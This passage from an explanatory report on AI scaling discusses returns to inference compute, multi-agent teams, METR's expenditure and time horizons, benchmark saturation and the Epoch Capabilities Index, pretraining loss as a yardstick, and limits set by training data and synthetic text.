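Training has changed how well models use this compute. Microsoft's *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that gains shrank as problems became more complex and that using more tokens did not always improve accuracy. McFadyen and colleagues found that, with large budgets, newer models solve more of the hard tasks, and more reliably. Even so, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that making up for a tenfold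 cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, close to the ratio Ord used.

### Teams of agents

Studies that equalise compute have mostly found that agents working as a team, dividing a task and exchanging messages, achieve no more than the same number of separate attempts. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) tested five team designs on questions that require combining several facts. With equal thinking budgets, a single agent matched or beat the teams unless something impaired its use of the context. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with two to three times the compute of a single agent scored the same as it did, 0.739.

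Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.1, the standard formula for correlated votes makes ten agents worth about five independent ones and a hundred worth about nine. Adding more agents never makes the group worth more than ten independent ones. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) fitted its own law to such teams and found little benefit beyond about ten agents on harder tasks, or three to five on easier ones.

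In September 2026, OpenAI announced that a much larger team of about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The run is weak evidence of how much a larger team helps, because OpenAI did not try a smaller one. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thought that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well, and gave the multi-agent approach less than 10% of the credit.

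Anthropic compared team sizes in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and found the largest improvement between one agent and ten. With two hours to work, teams of 100 agents far outperformed teams of 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time. Toby Ord estimates that the output of teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as the number of agents to the power 0.5 to 0.7. On that estimate, 100 agents finish a job 10 to 25 times as fast as one agent but use 4 to 10 times as much compute.

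The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, concludes that adding agents gives logarithmic or weaker returns on hard problems. But Understanding AI reports that in a September 2026 paper from Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley, teams of agents outscored single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had ample time and resources, and only a team completed one of the tasks. The examples are few, but they suggest that teams may sometimes add capability as well as speed.

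### When a person becomes cheaper

Even if an agent keeps improving with more compute, a person may eventually achieve more for the same money. METR (2026) proposed measuring when this happens with an "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent scores at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. The measure suits the common pattern in which agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones.

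METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two contributors, had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record, and concluded that a further 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with a budget of up to $10,000 for tokens and chip time.

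When METR re-ran the results, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, so their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. These figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work.

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
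| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in that human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120. The cost may be too low, because METR left out people's chip costs and much of their background thinking, and a higher human cost would lengthen the horizons. But the contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5, and called most of them "fiddling with knobs". METR tested no model newer than these two, although The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were already out.

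Agents that beat a human record may still cost more than human work would. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents worked on another track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of time. The better one cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%, but together they used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips, which would cost $35,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. At METR's rate, a 2% speedup costs about $5,000 in human work, though the two tracks are only loosely comparable.

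The comparison can look far better for AI on tasks that agents can complete. Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks for about 3% of the human cost at the task length where they succeed half the time. This is compatible with METR's result, because an agent can do a bounded job cheaply and still stop making progress on an open-ended one. If agents eventually outperform people at every budget, the curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will have no finite value. METR's note on metrics suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score instead.

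### The trend break with reasoning models

Progress over time also seems to have accelerated when models began to reason at length. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and tested how well each predicted later results. Three measures showed an acceleration: the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks), METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described these three measures best overall. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so the evidence for a sharp break is weaker than the evidence for faster progress.

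The fourth measure, based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent RL training on such conditions. The result could reflect limited inference compute, less relevant training, or both. The data also include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect.

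Epoch AI's trends measure improvement per year, not per unit of compute. Within the same few months, developers used more RL, models began to write reasoning tokens, and inference compute rose. These changes depend on one another, because RL teaches a model to reason usefully at length and every extra reasoning token takes inference compute. A chart comparing models from before and after these changes can show only their combined effect.

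Separating them would require testing a model before and after RL, with short and long reasoning each time. Suppose the scores were as follows.

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40 | 42 |
| After RL | 45 | 60 |

RL alone adds 5 points and longer reasoning alone adds 2, but together they add 20. The other 13 points come from the combination, so even this experiment could not attribute them to either one. Epoch AI's data mostly compare models that have neither with models that have both, and those models also differ in their pretraining.

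## Which yardstick of capability should the returns be measured on?

No single yardstick suits every use of compute, and the choice can determine whether a return looks large or absent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, can reason for longer if the user allows it more tokens. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* gives the model's scores at four settings.

| Tokens allowed for reasoning | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
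|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 3% | 136.2 |
| 16,000 | 47% | 4% | 138.3 |
| 32,000 | 53% | 3% | 139.1 |
| 64,000 | 58% | 3% | 139.2 |

OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of a high-school mathematics contest, and FrontierMath is a much harder set of problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines these with many other benchmarks. Longer reasoning raised the OTIS Mock AIME score by 36 points and the ECI by 3, but did not measurably improve the FrontierMath score. Pretraining loss would be the same in every row because it is measured on the pretrained model and doesn't depend on how long the finished model reasons.

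Researchers mostly use four kinds of yardstick.

| Yardstick | What it holds fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | The text to predict | Gains from RL and longer reasoning |
| Single benchmark | The tasks and the scoring rule | Gains among models that solve nearly all the tasks, or almost none |
| Combined index | The formula linking ability to test scores | Differences in what models are good at |
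| Time horizon | The success rate, usually 50% or 80% | Work without a clear goal or an automatic check |

### Saturation

A benchmark can measure progress only while models solve some of its tasks and fail others. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute raises a model's ability by the same amount, multiplying its odds of solving a problem (successes per failure) by 5.7. Models would then get these scores on an easy test and a hard one.

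| Compute (units) | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% |
| 10 | 85% | 15% |
| 100 | 97% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 97% |

On the easy test alone, returns seem to collapse after 100 units because a model that scores 97% can gain only 3 more points, however much compute its developer uses. On a test of 100 questions, moving from 97% to 99.5% means making two or three fewer mistakes, which could easily be luck.

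Real scores behave in much the same way. In Epoch AI's data, the original GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a math contest. GSM8K had little room left for improvement, while the contest was still too hard to show much. Two years later, contest scores were nearing the maximum too, rising from 77% for o3-mini to 84% for o3 and 91% for GPT-5, all at high reasoning settings. Over the same three models, FrontierMath scores went from 11% to 10% to 27%, and the ECI went from 140.5 to 144.3 to 149.6. The FrontierMath scores alone would suggest that progress stalled and then jumped, while the ECI shows two rises of similar size.

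Test designers can't fully avoid the problem. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a trade-off between sensitivity and range. Questions of similar difficulty make a test sensitive, but only over a narrow range of ability. Questions of varied difficulty cover a wider range, but the results are noisier because there are fewer questions at each level. Adding questions helps in either case.

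### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described what they called emergent abilities, which small models lack and larger ones have. On tasks such as three-digit addition, scores stayed near zero across a wide range of training compute and then rose sharply. If such jumps were common, a flat curve would be poor evidence that the next tenfold increase in compute would bring no improvement.

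Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many tasks gave credit only if every token of the answer was right. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model's chance of getting each one wrong halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 40% to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 0.6% to 11%, 35%, 60% and 78%. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a 0.6% success rate would score zero more often than not. When Schaeffer's team gave partial credit and used enough questions to detect rare successes, many apparent jumps became smooth curves.

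Later work mostly supports this account for averages. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on part of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, using models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. It tracked the average logarithm of the pass rate, which followed a power law. But larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones on individual problems.

Multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. If a model raises its probability for the right option from 20% to 30%, but also raises its probability for one wrong option from 25% to 35%, it still picks a wrong answer. A forecast therefore has to predict how probability shifts among the wrong options, which pretraining loss does not measure.

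The jumps still matter, even though partial-credit scoring smooths them out. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers needs every digit, so a rise from 0.6% to 60% in fully correct answers changes what the model is good for. The dispute was partly about which measure should count as the ability. Partial credit is better for detecting early progress, and all-or-nothing scoring is often closer to what users care about.

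### One scale for many tests

To follow progress after a test saturates, researchers need a way to connect it to harder ones. Ho and colleagues built the method on which the ECI is based. They assume that each model has a single ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha):

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A benchmark with a high slope has tasks of similar difficulty, so scores climb from near 0% to near 100% over a narrow range of ability.

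The formula lets us compare models that were never run on the same test. Suppose all slopes are 1 and test X has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on X, so its ability is 1. It also scores 50% on test Y, so Y's difficulty is 1. Model B was never run on X, but it scores 73% on Y, so its ability is 2. The formula then predicts that B would score 88% on X.

With real data, a program estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together:

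1. Ho's team collected 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with results on three or fewer.
2. The program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It adjusts them to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty on extreme values.
3. Many solutions fit equally well. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. The researchers therefore fixed an old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

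On this scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Epoch AI rescales such scores for the ECI so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 150. The index has since grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and scores for 264 models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version of the fit, which also estimates the uncertainty of each score.

The original fit used no information about release dates or training compute, so a researcher can plot ability against compute without having assumed a relationship between them. Ho and colleagues found that ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, although better algorithms account for part of the rise.

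A single number can't describe everything a model does. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained 71% of the variation on average, and some of its errors were systematic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Newer models show similar differences. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general ECI but trails it by 164 to 167 on a version built from software benchmarks.

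The mix of tests therefore affects the measured return. A developer that spends its extra compute on training for software tasks will appear to gain more on an index with many software benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight without adding information. The difficulty of very new benchmarks is also hard to estimate, because most models score near zero on them at first. Ho and colleagues think this leads the fit to overestimate their difficulty.

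### What one step on the index is worth

Equal steps on the index multiply a model's odds of success on a given test by the same factor, but the resulting gains can have very different values. On a test with a slope of 1, one step on Ho's original scale raises a model's success rate from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. A company that lets a program run unattended may care most about the move from 95% to 98%, which removes more than half of the failures. Someone who checks every answer would probably benefit more from the move from 50% to 73%.

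Epoch AI makes a similar point in its guide to the index. In theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but other things people care about need not rise linearly with the index. When the ECI launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. On that conversion, steady gains on the index would correspond to accelerating gains in task length. A model that handles one-hour tasks would handle four-hour tasks after gaining 10 points and sixteen-hour tasks after gaining 10 more.

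The spacing of the scale also depends on the choice of S-curve. A curve with a different shape could leave the models in much the same order but change the distances between them, and therefore whether a trend looks straight or bent.

Even if the scale is right, noise can look like a change in the rate of progress. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in that rate within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. On real data, it found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in spring 2024, several months before the first reasoning models. Given that false-alarm rate, the finding would be weak evidence by itself, though METR's time horizons suggested a similar acceleration.

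### Time horizons

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes the original 2025 version. METR combined three sets of tasks, ranging from small steps in software work that take between 1 and 30 seconds to research problems on which experts can make progress over eight hours. It estimated the human time for each task, had the models attempt them all, and fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the logarithm of that time. The curve can be written as

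success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and s sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and s is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours. If s is 0.5, the 50% horizon is still 8 hours, but the 80% horizon is only half an hour. Two models can tie at one success rate and be far apart at another, so a horizon means little unless the success rate comes with it.

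The unit is easier to grasp than index points, and it has covered a huge range of ability. GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts the horizon at about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon is also closely related to the index. In Ho's data, ability explained 85% of the variation in the horizon's logarithm.

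Time horizons also saturate. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and by early 2026 its suite was running out of them. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of about 6 hours, so the apparent doubling in two months could have been anything from no progress to a tenfold gain.

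A different objection is that METR's longer tasks also require different skills. *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence*, a forum post from before GPT-5's release, points out that the short tasks include simple web searches, while the long ones tend to need specialist skills, such as programming machine-learning systems. A model that had only learned more about machine learning would therefore appear to have improved at long tasks in general. The horizon thus mixes several abilities, much like the index, though its unit suggests something more specific.

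The tasks are also unusually tidy, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR rated their "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. The two sets of longer tasks averaged 3.2, and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, but that comparison doesn't cover work messier than the messiest task in the suite.

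### Benchmark horizons and real work

The best evidence so far on messier work comes from inside AI companies. In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published their models' success rates on tasks of different lengths from their own work. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from index scores are roughly nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

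The two sets of figures are not directly comparable. The longer horizons were calculated by applying the five-points-per-doubling rule to the models' index scores, not measured by running the models on METR's tasks. METR's task times are also for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Correcting for the full tenfold difference would still leave a gap of three or four times. Some of the companies' tasks may have been ambiguous or impossible. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this, but it is uncertain how large the adjustment should be.

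For the return to compute, whether the gap is growing matters more than how large it is. If real tasks were always 33 times shorter than benchmark tasks at the same success rate, the benchmark would overstate how capable models are, but each tenfold increase in compute would still double the real horizon as many times as the benchmark horizon. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, benchmark horizons overstate the return to compute as well as capability. A few months of data from one company can't establish this, especially as employees may hand over harder work as the models improve.

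### The case for loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, prefers a yardstick that needs no tasks at all. In his November 2026 essay for OpenAI, he argues that most of a model's general ability comes from pretraining, while RL, fine-tuning and prompting draw it out for particular uses. Pretraining loss therefore measures the source of the ability directly. (Pachocki mostly calls it perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.)

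His other main argument is that each benchmark is useful only for a limited range of models. GPT-2 and GPT-3 would fail most modern tests, and GPT-4 had largely saturated the tests of their day. Loss on a fixed set of unseen text can rank both weak and strong models. OpenAI used text from its own codebase to compare 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, which let Cotra and Denain detect the faster fall in loss since early 2026.

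GPT-4.5's loss was only about 3% lower than GPT-4o's, but it did far better on some tests. Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*, written just after the model's release in 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 scored 69% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 49% for GPT-4o and 31% for the original GPT-4.

In remarks quoted by Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that loss does not correspond to any task people care about and leaves out the gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. He also expects smaller falls in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the unknown floor. If the floor were 0.70, for example, a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would halve the removable loss, and a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 would then halve it again. On a chart of raw loss, progress would appear to slow even though each fall removed the same proportion of the removable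 loss.

Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.90 per token on a passage of 1,000 tokens, for a total of 900. If a new tokenizer splits the same passage into 900 tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the total is still 900, but the loss per token rises to 1.00. Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it doesn't, the chart could understate the improvement. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would avoid the problem.

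Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. Loss on code may not move with loss on medical writing or conversation, and a developer can lower its loss on code by training on more code. Companies use different text, so their scores are not directly comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes this objection to Microsoft's AI chief, among others.

### Kaplan's comparison of loss and index

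Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December 2026 by publishing the company's loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his caution that readers can compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves, since each company measures loss on its own data.

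Two of Kaplan's objections concern measurement. He argues that loss does not reflect gains from RL, and that developers can shift it by reorganising training or reformatting the test. To support the first, he compared loss with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The table uses figures from IT之家 and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
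|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

Loss would therefore rank GPT-4.5 above o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. All of OpenAI's work between GPT-4o and o3 would show almost no return when measured by loss, but a gain of 22 points on the index.

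The size of these gaps depends on the index. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic builds AECI from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, with only sparse links to Epoch AI's public data. AECI scores are therefore not directly comparable with scores on ECI, Epoch AI's public index. On ECI, o3 scores about 144 and GPT-4.5 about 136, a lead of 8 points instead of the 12 on AECI. Both indices rank o3 higher, so Kaplan's main point doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests.

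The comparison shows that loss misses a great deal, but not that RL supplied all of the difference. Reasoning models also use more inference compute, and an index score does not hold that fixed. Epoch AI's public scores can be used to roughly separate out the effect of inference compute for the Claude Sonnet models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0, its October 2024 update (informally called 3.6) scored 133.6, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 136.2 without extended reasoning and 139.2 with up to 64,000 tokens of it. About 6 of the 9 points gained from 3.5 to 3.7 therefore did not require extended reasoning, and the other 3 appeared only when the model could use more compute on each answer.

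## When is data the limit rather than compute?

In pretraining, data becomes the limit when a developer can afford a larger run but has no useful new text to train on. Extra compute then lowers the loss by less than the scaling law predicts, which can look to outsiders as if the method itself had stopped absorbing compute.

Using more compute in a training run requires a larger model, more tokens, or both. In the Chinchilla formula, enlarging the model doesn't reduce the part of the loss that comes from limited text. A developer who has run out of text can keep building larger models, but that part soon makes up most of the reducible loss. The other option is to train on the same text again.

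### What repeated text is worth

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured the value of repetition in 2023, using models of up to 9 billion parameters and runs of up to 900 billion tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, give the resulting formula as

D′ = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. R* is a fitted constant of about 15.

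*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains that the formula approximates a sum in which each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. With R* at 15, the drop is about 6% per pass, and even unlimited passes are worth only 16 passes over fresh data. Four passes are worth 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−0.2)), or about 3.7 fresh passes, and forty are worth about 15.

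Suppose a developer has 566 billion tokens, the right amount for a run of 10^23 FLOP under the corrected Chinchilla formula. The table shows the reducible loss as compute grows. In the last column, the developer scales the model as if text were unlimited and repeats the existing text to make up for the missing tokens.

| Compute (FLOP) | Unlimited new text | Same text, one pass | Same text, repeated |
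|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| 10^24 | 0.143 | 0.154 | 0.144 |
| 10^25 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 0.099 |
| 10^26 | 0.063 | 0.115 | 0.073 |

The last tenfold increase in compute removes only 10% of the reducible loss if the model makes a single pass over the same text, 27% if it repeats that text, and a third if it has new text. On these figures, a developer that ran out of new text could repeat what it had and see little reduction in gains until compute had grown a hundredfold.

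### Larger models gain less from repetition

Newer studies suggest that the 2023 formula is too optimistic, especially for large models. In the formula, an extra pass over the data never does harm, but in practice a model overfits if it sees the same text too often. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that Muennighoff's team removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting the curve.

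Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models, with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, for up to 16 passes over the data. They kept the Chinchilla formula, counted repeated tokens as new, and added a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form the penalty is P × R × N/U, where P is a fitted constant, R is the number of extra passes, N is the number of parameters, and U is the amount of unique text. Doubling the model's size or halving the unique text therefore doubles the penalty for each extra pass.

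They then asked each formula how best to use 2 × 10^19 FLOP on 500 million unique tokens, and trained the models it recommended.

| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| With the overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The penalty for repeating text favours spending compute on a larger model and fewer passes over the text. More compute still helps when text is scarce, but a developer who only added more passes would miss much of the gain.

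Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, kept the shape of the 2023 formula but let R* vary. In their experiments, R* shrank as models grew and as text per parameter increased. At 20 tokens per parameter, their fit gives an R* of about 19 for a 14-million-parameter model and about 4 for a 600-million-parameter model, the largest they trained. Extrapolating to 3 billion parameters gives about 2, which would make four passes worth 2.6 fresh copies instead of 3.7. The extrapolation may not hold, because Muennighoff's team had trained models 15 times larger than Qin's largest and still found that four passes worked almost as well as the same amount of fresh data.

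The direction of the effect is better established than its size. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on 100 to 400 million unique tokens. The Chinchilla formula predicts that having less text raises loss by the same amount in small and large models, but in these runs it raised loss more in the larger models. The last column of the first table is therefore probably a best case.

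### Fixed text and abundant compute

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They asked this because web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. Using only 200 million tokens of web text, they trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, far more than the roughly 10 million that would normally suit that much text.

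With the usual recipe, adding passes over the data or parameters eventually raised the loss. Two changes helped: much stronger weight decay and ensembling. Weight decay pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step, which makes the model less likely to memorise its text. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Ensembling means training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

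| Recipe | Lowest achievable loss | Text the usual recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 3.75 | 1× |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× |
| Strong weight decay and ensembling | 3.17 | 5.17× |

The last two losses are extrapolations, one to a single infinitely large model and the other to infinitely many such models. The best ensemble actually trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. Replacing text with compute is therefore possible, but it takes far more compute. Training the ensemble, with about 16 passes over the text per model, took roughly 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, some ten thousand times the compute of an ordinary compute-optimal run on 200 million tokens.

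An ensemble also takes a lot of compute to use, because every member has to run. The researchers avoided this by having an ensemble of eight models generate text, then training a single model on a mixture of that text and the original data. The new model was an eighth of the ensemble's size and kept 83% of its advantage.

Gains were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, still thousands of times fewer than frontier developers use. In a separate test on mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6%, against 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion. Some of this apparent saving in data came from better tuning, because a smaller batch size and repeated passes had already raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 35.8%, while the 73-billion-token run kept its original settings.

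Weight decay also explains an advantage claimed for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reported that they outperform ordinary models when data is limited. Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of model on 100 million unique tokens. With the usual weight decay, the diffusion model reached a lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model reached 3.48 and the ordinary model 3.42, so most of the advantage had come from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

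Xu's team still got a small improvement by also training ordinary models on copies of the text with random tokens hidden, equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. This required a second run through the model for each batch, so it was another way of using extra compute to make up for limited data. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) adds an extra training stage before training on ordinary text, and treats it as an alternative to spending the same spare compute on weight decay or ensembling.

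### How much text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition, and expected developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) keeps that range and concludes that frontier runs could use the whole stock before 2030, especially if developers overtrain their models.

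Epoch AI finds that training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. If that rate continues, they will grow tenfold in 2.3 years, so the tenfold uncertainty in the stock of data changes the date at which it runs out by only about that long. Images, video and audio might increase the stock tenfold or more, which would delay that date by about the same amount again, provided that training on them improves useful abilities as much as training on text does.

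Good text is much scarcer than text in general. DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered public dataset, keeps about 1% of the web archive Common Crawl, or 3.8 trillion tokens. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 16 trillion tokens, so a developer with only that dataset would have to train on it more than four times.

How strictly to filter training data depends on compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares training on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl with training on five filtered versions of it. Small models did best on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample once they had trained for long enough. The larger models even learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled into random order.

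More compute thus increases the effective stock of data by making poor text usable. But Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would beat training on a standard filtered version only at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they cite for frontier pretraining, so filtering remains worthwhile at present budgets.

### What synthetic text adds

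Models can generate plenty of synthetic text, but its usefulness for training is limited by how much a model can learn from each token. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. A model can generate only text that reflects what it has learned, unless something else adds information, such as a program that tests whether generated code works.

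Qin and colleagues tested the simplest kind of synthetic text, paraphrases. A model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrote each web document up to 16 times, as questions, tables and similar formats. At 20 training tokens per parameter, paraphrases helped more than repeating the original text for models below about 50 million parameters, and less for models above about 190 million. By extrapolation, the researchers expect paraphrasing to be ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

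In earlier studies, rephrased text made pretraining about 3 times faster, or 5 to 10 times faster when it made up 30% of the mixture. The results may be compatible, since a method can reach a given loss sooner without lowering the best loss that a fixed collection of text allows. A stronger rewriting model might also add knowledge that the original documents lack.

Synthetic text can help even when it adds no outside information, by using extra compute to extract more from the same documents. Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on their 200 million tokens and had it generate more text. They then trained a fresh model of the same size on the original and generated text together. The best model trained directly on the original text had a loss of 3.57, while the new one came close to 3.43, the lowest loss a single model of unlimited size could reach.

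None of this shows that synthetic text can replace new human text in the largest training runs. The Living Library's summary of the 2026 Stanford AI Index reports that synthetic data has not yet proved a full substitute for real data in pretraining.

### Tasks for reinforcement learning

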